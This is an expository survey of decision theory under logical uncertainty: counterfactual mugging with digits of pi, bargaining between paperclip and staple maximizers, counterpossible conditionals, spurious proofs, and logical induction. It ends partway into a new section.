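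*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* argues that even a small chance that we are in a simulation greatly raises the importance of short-term help relative to work for the distant future. If most of an agent's copies are in short-lived simulations, they all make the same choice, so deciding to help someone today helps many people. Work for the distant future makes a difference only when done by the few copies that have one. Matolcsi can reply that more is at stake in the real world than in all the simulations together, because they use only part of its resources. But an agent has to multiply those stakes by the chance that its work will change how the resources are used, which may be very small.

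## Should an agent still care about worlds where a proven theorem is false?

An agent that has proved a theorem could ignore every case in which the theorem is false. It would then have no reason to pay for a machine that delivers an enormous payoff only if the theorem is false. But it would also turn down bargains it would gladly have made before finding the proof. Decision theorists disagree about these bargains, and in particular about whether an agent should keep giving weight to an impossible world (a described situation in which some mathematical truth is false) after learning that it is impossible.

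### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, an uncomputed mathematical fact. If the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the $100.

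An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has a credence of one half that it is even. Its two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Digit odd | Digit even | Value by the prior credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent knows that the digit is 8, only the results for an even digit still apply, so the agent will certainly lose $100 by paying.

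The numbers are the same as with the coin, but the coin could have landed heads, whereas nothing could have made the digit odd. Nesov designed the case to challenge this distinction. An agent works out what would have happened on heads by replacing one piece of information in its mind with another, and he thinks it can do the same with a digit of pi. Whether the result describes anything coherent is a separate question. He believes the agent should probably pay, though he reports changing his mind about the mugging more than once.

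A commenter on Nesov's post points out that a predictor could look up the digit first, offer the game only if it is even, and so reliably take people's money. Nesov replies that his predictor decides to play without regard to the digit, which keeps the prior credence at one half. An agent that suspected a trick would have a higher credence in an even digit. If that credence were above 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, refusing to pay would be the better policy even before anyone calculated the digit.

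The agent also can't justify paying by doubting its own arithmetic. The predictor never makes mistakes and asks for money only if the digit is even, so the request alone shows that the digit is even. If the agent pays, it does so for the sake of a case it knows to be impossible.

### Paperclips and staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai (2012) raises the stakes and replaces the predictor's forecast with a deal between two agents. One cares only about maximizing the number of paperclips, and the other only about maximizing the number of staples. An honest and immensely powerful being has calculated the millionth digit of pi and built a universe to match it.

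| Millionth digit of pi | Who controls the universe | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip maximizer | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | The staples maximizer | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximizer checks the calculation for itself. The staples maximizer then asks for control of the universe. It argues that before either knew the digit, they would both have agreed to hand control to each other.

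It is right about what they would have agreed to. If neither agent ever hands over control, the paperclip maximizer initially expects 0.5 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips. If both always hand over control, it expects 0.5 × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹, ten billion times as many. The figures for staples are the same. But the paperclip maximizer now knows the digit is odd, so it gets 10¹⁰ paperclips if it keeps control and none if it hands control over.

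The paperclip maximizer gains from being willing to hand over control only if the staples maximizer would have done the same had the digit been even, so their decisions have to be logically correlated. One commenter on Dai's post would make the trade with an agent known to use the same decision procedure, but says no human could talk them into it because they couldn't be sure the human would have done the same in their place.

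Another commenter compares the problem to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which learning the digit makes both players worse off, whatever the digit is. Before they learn it, each can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what it wants if they agree to hand over control. Once they know it, the player in control can get at most 10¹⁰, and the other gets nothing because it has nothing to offer in return. The commenter suspects that something has gone wrong. A lone agent can usually expect free information to do it no harm, because it can ignore it.

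An agent that is wary of staking everything on one fact still has reason to take the deal. A third commenter reports valuing paperclips in proportion to their number when comparing branches of a quantum event, but logarithmically when comparing possible answers to a mathematical question. Suppose that n paperclips are worth the base-10 logarithm of n + 1. Before it knows the digit, the paperclip maximizer then values keeping control at about 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the swap at about 0.5 × 20 = 10. This makes the swap twice as good as keeping control, instead of ten billion times as good.

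Dai also gives a more practical example, in which two people building an AI together have to agree on its goals without knowing how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them. They could decide now how much weight each person's goals receive, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know more. They could instead program in both sets of goals and let the AI find a compromise later. If the staples maximizer is right, perhaps they should even bargain as though they knew less than they already do. Dai doesn't choose between these options. A commenter thinks that one person with conflicting values faces the same problem and may do better to keep those values separate for now than to merge them into a single weighted average.

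### Writing a successor

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for continuing to care about the refuted case. It imagines that an agent facing Nesov's version of the mugging can write a program to take its place. With a premise that its author states in the comments on Dai's post, the argument has six steps:

1. A good decision theory recommends whatever the agent would earlier have wanted to commit itself to doing.
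2. Making a commitment is equivalent to writing a successor, a program that will act in the agent's place and pass on its winnings.
3. The agent doesn't have the computing power to find the digit, but its successor will.
4. The agent has only one thing to decide about the successor, which is whether it pays if the predictor asks.
5. Writing "pay" has the same results as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
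6. The agent has a credence of one half that the digit is odd, and it uses such credences to bet on digits it hasn't computed.

The agent should therefore write a successor that pays. The successor will calculate the digit, find the answer as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, and hand over the $100 anyway. By the first step, an agent in the successor's position should pay too, even if it wrote no successor. To behave like this in general, an agent would need a logical prior, which assigns fixed weights to mathematical statements, and would have to keep using it after proving or refuting them.

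Writing a successor that calculates the digit before deciding doesn't avoid the fourth step. The predictor asks for payment only if the digit is even, so a successor that receives the request already knows the digit is even, and one that pays only if the digit is odd will never pay.

The fifth and sixth steps are also hard to reject. An agent that wrote "refuse" would turn down a bet that risks $100 to win $10,000 at a credence of one half. The person who proposed the argument concedes that it may show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent uncertainty about mathematics. But an agent that gave up such probabilities would also lose its basis for ordinary bets on mathematics, such as the one with the 99% reliable calculator.

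A successor that pays can still use other things it learns. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a mugging in which the agent receives $2 if a hidden bit is 1, as long as it would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent can look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. If it doesn't look, paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Looking first is therefore worth $0.625 on average.

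This works only if the predictor holds the second bit fixed when it considers the other value of the hidden bit. If the predictor would change both bits, the agent should choose its policy without looking. By the same reasoning, an agent should want its successor to use any mathematics that the predictor holds fixed, and to disregard only what the predictor would change along with the digit.

An agent may also want to rewrite itself for reasons unrelated to predictors. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016) considers an agent that notices its method for handling logical uncertainty will not update its credences in the usual way when it learns something new. The agent can predict from its current credences that its future self will do worse than it could, so it will tend to replace the method. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study when agents keep their properties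 over time and sketch some basic results for several versions of updateless choice.

The fourth step involves only one decision, which makes the agent's job look easier than it usually would be. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) compares learning from observation with learning mathematics. An agent that already knows all of mathematics can choose a policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. If its later selves will know more mathematics than it does, the early agent can't write down a response to everything they might prove. It has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand and make sure the program still serves its goals. The successor argument gives the agent a reason to want this, but doesn't show how to do it.

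### Would you pay because 2 + 2 = 4?

The main objection to paying is that the argument for it seems to apply equally to facts that everybody knows. A commenter on Nesov's post asks whether Nesov would still pay if the predictor replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with the number 0. Dai asks what deal the paperclip maximizer would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. If what an agent should do can still depend on ignorance it has overcome, it is unclear why only its most recent ignorance should count.

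A defender of paying can answer that the successor argument depends on what the agent doesn't know when it writes its successor. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that an agent would never have committed to paying if 1 = 1, because it would already have known that 1 = 1. At Nesov's stakes, the agent writes "pay" only if its credence that it will lose is below about 99%. Its credence that 2 + 2 = 4 is far higher, so if the predictor asks for money whenever 2 + 2 = 4, the agent writes "refuse".

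This answer gets weaker as the stakes rise. At Dai's stakes, the agent should agree to hand over control unless its credence that it will be in control is above roughly 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose the being gives the paperclip maximizer control if 1 + 1 = 2, and the agent has a credence of one in a billion that even this is false. Agreeing to the swap is then worth 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹ expected paperclips, compared with about 10¹⁰ for keeping control, so the agent should agree. As in Pascal's mugging, a tiny credence is enough if the payoff is large enough. To rule out such bargains at any stakes, the agent would need a credence of exactly 1 in the simplest facts of arithmetic.

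The defender's answer also makes an agent's decisions depend on its history. Two successors could know the same mathematics and face the same request, yet one would pay and the other refuse because their authors had known different amounts. This is odd, though perhaps no odder than one person keeping a promise that another never made. The answer also doesn't settle when an agent should fix its prior, which a general rule would have to specify. The argument's author suggests, in a comment on Dai's post, that an AI might start from whatever its programmer doesn't know.

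### Learning where one is and learning what exists

The regress would be less of a problem if some difference between proofs and observations explained why an agent should pay after seeing a coin but not after calculating a digit. Nesov proposes such a difference in the discussions under Dai's post and *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. An updateless agent normally works with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When the agent sees that the coin landed tails, it learns which of those worlds it is in, but the world where the coin landed heads stays in the collection. The agent's uncertainty about the coin is indexical, meaning that it concerns the agent's own location among the things it takes to exist.

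The agent learns something about the collection itself when it calculates the digit. There never was a world in which the digit was odd, so the $10,000 the agent would have received there has no value. Nesov compares opening a box with using a calculator. Some possible worlds contain a full box and others an empty one, so looking inside helps the agent work out which world it is in. But a working calculator gives the same answer in every world. He tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay, but says he doesn't know how an agent should judge a policy when following one branch of it reveals something about the value of the others.

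In Dai's problem, this reasoning favors keeping control. Two agents that want to coordinate can base their joint plan on anything they both know, and both can calculate the digit. A plan that uses the digit gives everything to the agent in control, because the other agent's prize exists only in a world that was never possible.

*Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* reaches a similar view from a different starting point. It treats probabilities as a measure of how much an agent cares about different possible worlds. Its author writes as Coscott and is probably Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. On this view, someone who says that a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. They would rather have a dollar in the heads futures, even though they don't want the coin to land heads.

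A commenter asks how this works for logical coins. If the digit really is 8, the worlds in which it is 8 and the worlds in which 1 + 1 = 2 are the same set, because each includes every world. An agent can hardly care a tenth as much about one as about the other. Coscott replies that logical uncertainty keeps its ordinary probabilities and that only indexical uncertainty becomes a matter of value. Coscott says this holds "at least for now", but might come to believe that logically inconsistent universes exist, and would then treat them in the same way. Garrabrant later counted the lack of updateless choice about computations as one of two major obstacles to a decision theory based on logical induction.

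Other commenters doubt that location and mathematics can be separated this clearly. One imagines an empirical fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. To someone outside the safe, not knowing what is in it feels exactly like not knowing the answer. Nesov can reply that the contents vary between worlds while the combination doesn't, though he accepts that there is no sharp boundary.

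Determinism is more of a threat to the distinction. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks what people would say about the mugging if they lived in a deterministic universe, where events can still look random to anyone without enough computing power. Given the laws of such a universe and its starting state, the result of a coin toss follows by calculation, just as a digit of pi does. If several starting states are possible, the agent can still treat the toss as evidence about which world it is in. But if the laws allow only one, a coin that landed tails could never have landed heads, and anyone who refuses to pay when the mugging depends on a digit of pi should also refuse when it depends on a coin.

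An agent that can act before it calculates also poses a problem for the distinction. Suppose the being in Dai's problem explains the rules to the paperclip maximizer before the maximizer knows the digit, and offers to replace it with an agent that would later hand over control. Given the maximizer's credences, accepting raises the expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹, so it seems to have no good reason to refuse. But if it should accept, then before learning the digit it would have chosen to get rid of a decision theory that keeps control. A commenter who had defended keeping control admitted that this challenge was confusing and that they no longer knew the right decision.

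That commenter suggests the problem may involve four agents, the two maximizers in the actual world and the same two in the impossible one. The four could choose a joint plan using only what they all have in common, which excludes the digit, and then each could look up its own part. This would make the 10²⁰ paperclips available again, but the real agents would have to negotiate with agents that could not exist.

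### Bargains with the roles reversed

Some commenters think an agent can have a good reason to hand over control without caring about anything impossible. One of them argues, under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, that if there are a vast number of universes, similar games are probably being played in many of them, with the roles reversed in about half. A paperclip maximizer that hands over control here can then expect staples maximizers that reason the same way to hand over control in other universes, which will then fill up with real paperclips. On this view, the game doesn't need to involve pi. The being could offer one of the two agents a choice between 10¹⁰ units of its own good and 10²⁰ of the other's, and the agent should still choose the other's.

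Very little correlation is enough at these stakes. Let r be the expected number of additional staples maximizers that hand over control elsewhere if the paperclip maximizer does so here. Handing over control gives up 10¹⁰ paperclips and gains r × 10²⁰, so it is worthwhile if r is more than one in ten billion. In Nesov's mugging, the agent needs to expect only one additional $10,000 payment for every hundred times it hands over $100. But those payments go to other agents, so they give the agent a reason to pay only if it cares about other agents' winnings. A paperclip maximizer meets this condition because it values paperclips wherever they are.

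The argument doesn't work for every pair of goals. The same commenter imagines an agent that wants paperclips and equally dislikes staples, and a second agent with the opposite preferences. If both hand over control whenever they have it, the first agent gains 10²⁰ in one universe and loses 10²⁰ in another. If both keep control, it gains 10¹⁰ in one and loses 10¹⁰ in the other. Both policies give it a total of zero, so it has no reason to make the trade.

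How the being chose its question also matters. One commenter on Dai's post would hand over control if the being had picked a position between 1 and 84 at random and then looked up that digit of pi. If the being had searched for a position with an odd digit, the commenter would want to know why. In the discussion of the successor argument, another commenter considers a being that asks whether a digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, having picked those numbers for reasons unrelated to pi. They would give "yes" a 30% chance even for the tenth digit, though that digit is easy to look up. Their answer to the regress is that an agent can reasonably pay when the fact is obvious, provided that the being might just as easily have asked about a fact that went the other way.

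The paper that presents the successor argument tests this position with a one-off case, in which the agent cares about only one world. That world contains a single game, and the program that generates the world specifies the millionth digit of pi. No other games exist, so r is zero, and the paperclip maximizer should keep control.

A commenter replies that the agent needs to know where the program came from. If another being wrote it, the agent can ask how that being chose the digit. If the program is just the laws of physics, the commenter would treat the digit like an ordinary coin, but doubts that physics would produce a bargain that depends on whether 2 + 2 = 5. The author answers that physics might produce one that depends on a much harder fact, which a later version of the agent would find as trivial as 2 + 2 = 4.

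The commenter's questions make sense for any real offer, but they don't resolve the test case. Asking how someone chose the digit brings back other ways the game could have gone, which the one-off case excludes by definition. If nobody chose the digit and there are no other games, a person who wants to pay only for the sake of real worlds has to refuse.

Nesov thinks that anyone who relies on other games has changed the problem. An agent that keeps control does as well as possible in each game taken by itself, and he would rather restate the problem to specify which other games count. His opponent replies that about half of all logical coins come up heads, and that a good decision theory should do well across problems of this type. The opponent admits that assuming a range of other predictors is "cheating".

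### The premise that divides them

All parties can accept that an agent that doesn't know the digit should write a successor that pays, because this is just a favorable bet. They disagree about the first step of the argument, which applies the same verdict to an agent that already knows the digit.

Someone who refuses to pay in the original mugging rejects that step for every kind of learning, so they also refuse when the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. People who would pay for the coin disagree about whether to pay for the digit. Nesov's distinction allows them to accept the step for observations and reject it for proofs. The successor argument gives them no reason to treat the two differently, since whoever writes the successor is equally ignorant in both cases.

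Nobody in these discussions has a general proof of the first step. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether agents that do what they would have committed to always do better than others. The reply is that they can't, because the world might punish agents for committing themselves. Another participant still thinks such agents do much better overall, with some exceptions, such as an agent that knows more than the predictor forecasting it.

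With an ordinary coin, a defender of the step can say that agents disposed to pay do better on average over outcomes that could really have happened. A single digit of pi has only one possible outcome, so the average can be calculated only from credences that the agent has since corrected. A collection of different digits does give a real average, but then the agent is paying because of other real games.

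The successor argument treats a logical prior as very likely the right answer for someone deciding what kind of AI to write. It treats Dai's question, which is what decision theory he himself should follow, as much harder. A programmer who doesn't know the digit has a clear reason to program an AI to pay, but an agent that knows the digit and has made no earlier commitment can't cite that reason as its own.

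The answer also depends on how the agent interprets its prior weights. If they express beliefs about which worlds exist, a proof should remove the weight from any world it rules out. If they express how much the agent cares about each world, as the successor argument suggests, a proof doesn't have to change them, just as someone can still care about a friend's wishes after learning that the friend has died. As with betting odds, the agent's choices alone won't show which view it holds.

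*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a reason to pay in Nesov's mugging that doesn't require caring about impossible worlds. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to calculate what the agent would do if the digit were even. That calculation takes place in the real world, and its result determines whether the agent receives a real $10,000. The agent can influence the result by being disposed to pay. This reason doesn't carry over to a one-off version of Dai's problem, because the paperclip maximizer's reward depends on a staples maximizer that controls an impossible universe, and nobody in the actual universe calculates what the staples maximizer would do. If the paperclip maximizer hands over control in this version, it gives up 10¹⁰ real paperclips only because it once didn't know a digit of pi.

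## Can a world where a theorem is false be described consistently?

Suppose the predictor in Nesov's mugging uses the millionth digit of pi, which is odd. Before handing over the $10,000, it has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. This question seems to have no answer in classical logic.

The definition of pi implies that the digit is odd, so supposing that it is even leads to a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose the digit both is and isn't odd. Since it is odd, the statement "the digit is odd or the agent pays" is true. Since it isn't odd, the second half of that statement must be true, so the agent pays. The same steps also show that the agent refuses.

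### Is the mugging well defined?

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the mugging makes no sense if the agent checks the digit before deciding. If the digit is odd, the agent can't correctly find that it is even, so there is no fact about what the agent would do after such a finding. If the agent doesn't check, the problem is well defined, because the predictor can lie about the digit and see what the agent does. The commenter thinks that asking what the agent would do if its calculation went wrong raises a different question, which is whether the agent can trust its own mind.

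A reply accepts that the problem can't be fully stated until the predictor has an answer about an impossible case, which makes it almost as hard to state as to solve. Dai thinks his paperclip problem avoids this objection because working out what the staples maximizer would have done with an even digit is part of solving the problem, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

Another commenter suggests looking at the agent's program. Suppose the program calls a function that returns 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then pays or refuses depending on the result. The predictor can read the program to see what it would do if the function returned 0, even if the function will return 1.

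This suggestion led to the general rule that if an impossible supposition seems to imply two incompatible results, we should accept the one with the shorter proof. The proof that the agent pays if the digit is even is short, because it only requires reading the relevant lines of the agent's program. A proof that the agent refuses in that case is longer, because it has to use explosion, which requires first proving that the millionth digit is odd.

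The rule works less well for digits that are easy to calculate. The first decimal digit of pi is 1, so assuming it is even quickly leads to a contradiction, from which any claim about what would happen can be proved. A commenter asks why an agent should be penalized because a digit has a quick proof. The reply is that a logical coin may have to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent.

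### When the shorter proof gives the wrong answer

Scott Garrabrant conjectured more generally that if the proof that A implies B is much shorter than any proof that A implies not-B, then B really would be the case if A were. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with two short programs, one for an agent and one for its surroundings. Both refer to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The program for the surroundings determines the agent's payoff as follows.

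| Action | If Peano arithmetic is consistent | If it is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

The agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 would give it 10. If it finds one, it takes action 1, and otherwise it takes action 2. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets 5. Since the axioms are in fact consistent, it seems clear that action 1 would have given it 10. Yet there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 gives it 0:

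1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. Then Peano arithmetic must be consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if it has found a proof that action 1 gives it 10, so there is such a proof.
3. From that proof, one can prove in Peano arithmetic that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which contradicts the first step.

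There is no proof that action 1 gives 10, so the conjecture favors the wrong answer, 0. The mistake comes from the second step, where we infer from the agent's action that its search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. When we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we normally hold the causes of the act fixed and change only its effects. Nobody has found a good equivalent of this for logical relationships.

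Limiting the agent's search doesn't help. A proof of the right answer then exists too, but it is too long for the agent to find, while the proof of the wrong answer is still short. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes another version of the conjecture, but that version also turned out to have a counterexample.

### Impossible worlds in philosophy

A counterpossible is a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition. On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the 1960s and 1970s, "if A were true, B would be true" means roughly that B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. There is no possible world where the millionth digit of pi is even, so this account counts every conditional that supposes it is even as true. That includes both "if the digit were even, the agent would have paid"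 and "if the digit were even, the agent would have refused".

This conflicts with how people use such conditionals. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It seems correct to say that if P = NP, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, even if someone eventually proves that P and NP are different. It seems false to say that encryption would become more secure.

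Schwarz supports the standard account in *On Functional Decision Theory* by pointing to how mathematicians use impossible suppositions in proofs. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. But they want to find a contradiction, while someone who asks about encryption wants to know what else would change and would find it unhelpful to hear that everything would.

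In *Impossible Worlds* (2019), Francesco Berto and Mark Jago defend an account that includes impossible worlds as well as possible ones. The approach goes back at least to Daniel Nolan's work in the 1990s, and philosophers are still developing the logic of counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). In the simplest version, an impossible world is a set of sentences that count as true there, which can include "the millionth digit is even" without including everything that follows from it. The conditional about the agent is then true if the agent pays in the most similar of these worlds.

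This avoids explosion, but it leaves open which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. Even if we want these worlds to be as logical as possible, we can't require them to respect every step of reasoning. A proof is a chain of steps, so a world that respected each one would contain every theorem, including the one that is supposed to be false there. At least one step must therefore fail in each impossible world, and the predictor's answer may depend on which.

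### Worlds that survive a finite list of theorems

Benja Fallenstein suggested deciding where logic breaks down by requiring each world to be consistent with only a limited number of theorems. A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of Peano arithmetic shorter than 3↑↑↑3 symbols. Worlds that contradict any of the first 4↑↑↑↑4 theorems (a far larger number) are discarded. The remaining worlds get equal weight, and the credence in a sentence is the share of them in which it is true.

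For a much smaller example, suppose the only sentences are "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". There are four ways to mark them true or false. The theorem that exactly one is true eliminates two of these worlds and leaves each sentence with a credence of one half. If we add the theorem that the digit is odd, only the true world remains.

The agent compares policies by calculating the expected utility of each one in the worlds where it follows that policy, so every policy needs at least one such world. Fallenstein guarantees this with a rule that if the agent finds a policy it follows in none of the remaining worlds, it must follow that policy immediately. The agent never finds such a policy. If it did, it would follow the policy, so the true world would be one where it does so. No theorem can refute the true world, so that world would still be among the remaining ones, contradicting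 the claim that the agent follows the policy in none of them.

The trick leaves the agent's own choice open but fixes the digit. The list of theorems is long enough to include the value of any digit of pi that a computer could calculate, so it rules out every world where the millionth digit is even. Fallenstein accepted that counterfactual mugging would need a prior that leaves distant digits uncertain, but didn't construct one. A commenter objected that this avoids the hard part of the problem, which is how to reconcile the probabilities from short proofs with the certainty from long ones.

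### Changing an algorithm in a graph

Soares and Fallenstein want to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output.

Their first attempt uses causal graphs, whose arrows lead from causes to effects. To find the effects of an act, we remove the arrows that lead into it, set the act to a chosen value and follow the arrows that lead out. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary causal graph, changing the agent's act doesn't affect the copy, so the agent defects, just as a follower of CDT answers D in the donation game.

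Soares and Fallenstein add a point to the graph to represent the algorithm that both players run, with arrows to both players' acts. Changing the algorithm's output changes both acts, so the agent compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. The method could also handle an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

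But nobody knows how to draw such a graph in general. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. It would also need to know how changing its algorithm affects similar algorithms that never refer to it.

A digit of pi raises the same difficulty. If we change the millionth digit from odd to even, we presumably also have to change the sum of the first million digits. It is less clear whether we should change the formula that generates the digits and, if we do, whether the circumference of a circle changes too.

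### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that a given action leads to it, and it chooses the first action that has such a proof. Against an exact copy of itself, the program finds no proof that either action gives 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, so it cooperates.

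The program can fail badly when an agent provably doesn't take some action. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low give 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the program to find the best action for an agent that always takes Low. There is a proof that this agent doesn't take Med, so by explosion there is also a proof that if the agent takes Med, it gets 3. If the program checks Med before High, it will recommend Med. Decision theorists call such a proof spurious because it is valid but doesn't describe what the action would lead to.

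The program doesn't have this problem when it searches for proofs about its own choice, a case that Benson-Tilsen (2014) had already studied. Suppose there were a proof that the program doesn't take a certain action. By explosion, there would also be a proof that this action leads to the best outcome, so the program would take either this action or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. The first proof rules out this action, so the program must take the other one, and it really does get the best outcome. If the program can't get the best outcome, there can be no such proof about any action, so the program won't be misled.

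This protection depends on the program being able to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always do. An agent with limited resources has to rely on the proofs it finds. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a malicious searcher that gives the agent a spurious proof. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and the searcher provides a proof that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. The agent therefore takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the conditional is true, and the agent won't find a mistake in the proof however carefully it checks.

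Löb's theorem makes such a proof possible. If one can prove in Peano arithmetic that a statement would be true if it had a proof there, then the statement has a proof there. Here, a proof that the $10 is worthless would cause the agent to leave it, which would make the statement true.

Even when the search works perfectly, it covers only different actions by the agent. An agent that already knows the digit of pi won't consider cases where the digit is different, so it will refuse to pay in the logical version of counterfactual mugging.

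### Choosing proofs at random

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes how Vladimir Slepnev, who proposed the successor argument, and Paul Christiano tried to extend the search to different digits. They wanted to give weight to theories that might be inconsistent, such as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even.

They first tried to build such theories by adding axioms at random and rejecting any that led to a contradiction through a short proof. This can get stuck, because a statement and its negation may both lead to short contradictions. They then tried scoring each theory by how many consistency requirements it met. B counted as a consequence of A if adding B to A didn't lower the best possible score. Under this definition, the consistency and the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic are both consequences of Peano arithmetic, because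 by Gödel's theorem adding either one doesn't produce a contradiction.

The attempt they considered successful generates proofs at random, with shorter proofs more likely. To predict an action's outcome, the agent looks only at valid proofs that start from that action and end with some amount of utility. The probability of each amount is the share of these proofs that end with it. Suppose each extra line halves the chance of generating a proof, and there is one natural proof and one spurious proof ten lines longer. The natural proof is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, so its conclusion gets a probability of about 99.9%.

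The agent can give weight to both cases by doing this in a theory where the digit is even and in one where it is odd. But the method still relies on short proofs being more trustworthy than long ones. In the later example with Peano arithmetic and the two actions, it would apparently assign probability 1 to the wrong answer, because there are proofs that action 1 gives 0 and none that it gives 10.

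### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction takes a different approach, in which credences come from a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's credence. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out the trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

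Suppose, for example, that shares in "the nth digit of pi is 7" always cost 20 cents for large n. A trader could sell one share for each digit, receiving 20 cents each time and paying $1 for about one digit in ten. It would average 10 cents of profit per share and could go on forever. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated.

This weakens the requirement that an agent avoid Dutch books. A bookie who has calculated a particular digit can still win money from the reasoner, but no efficient method lets a bookie win an unlimited amount. To find suitable prices, Garrabrant and colleagues combine the possible traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and set prices at which it would make no trades. The prices eventually become consistent with one another, though this can take an extremely long time.

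Garrabrant and colleagues would like a good reasoner to give sensible answers about impossible cases too. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might say that there would be elliptic curves of a kind that the theorem's proof rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's performance on such questions "interesting but unclear".

The difficulty is that a conditional credence is a ratio, here of two prices. Once someone has proved that the digit is odd, the prices of "the digit is even and the agent pays" and "the digit is even" both approach zero, and the market then constrains their ratio only weakly.

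The ratio can become unreliable even before there is a proof. *Counterfactual Induction* explains that a logical inductor can learn that a series of statements is false and give them very low prices long before anyone refutes them. Suppose "the digit is even" costs $0.0001 and "the digit is even and the agent pays" costs $0.00009, so the conditional credence is 90%. If a trader pushes the second price down to $0.00001, a change of less than a hundredth of a cent, the conditional credence falls to 10%. Mistakes this small cost the market almost nothing, so there is little pressure to correct them. The agent could use prices from before it learned anything about the digit, but those prices may also reflect very little knowledge of its own program.

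*Counterfactual Induction* tries to base the values directly on the lengths of proofs. Suppose A is false, and it takes 1,000 lines to derive a contradiction from it. If adding B shortens the derivation to 100 lines, then B fits badly with A and should have a low value in the world where A is true. The simplest version would give B a value of 100/1,000, or 0.1.

These values don't behave like probabilities, even after several adjustments. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and each has a value of about one half. In any ordinary market, the four probabilities must add up to 1, so a trader can buy a ticket on each event for $1 in total. The tickets are together worth $2, so the market loses $1 whatever prices it chooses. The proposed solution is to let the value of "one of these events happens" be less than the sum of the events' separate values. An agent can still use such values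 to compare actions, but it no longer has credences in the usual sense.

### Learning that something is provable

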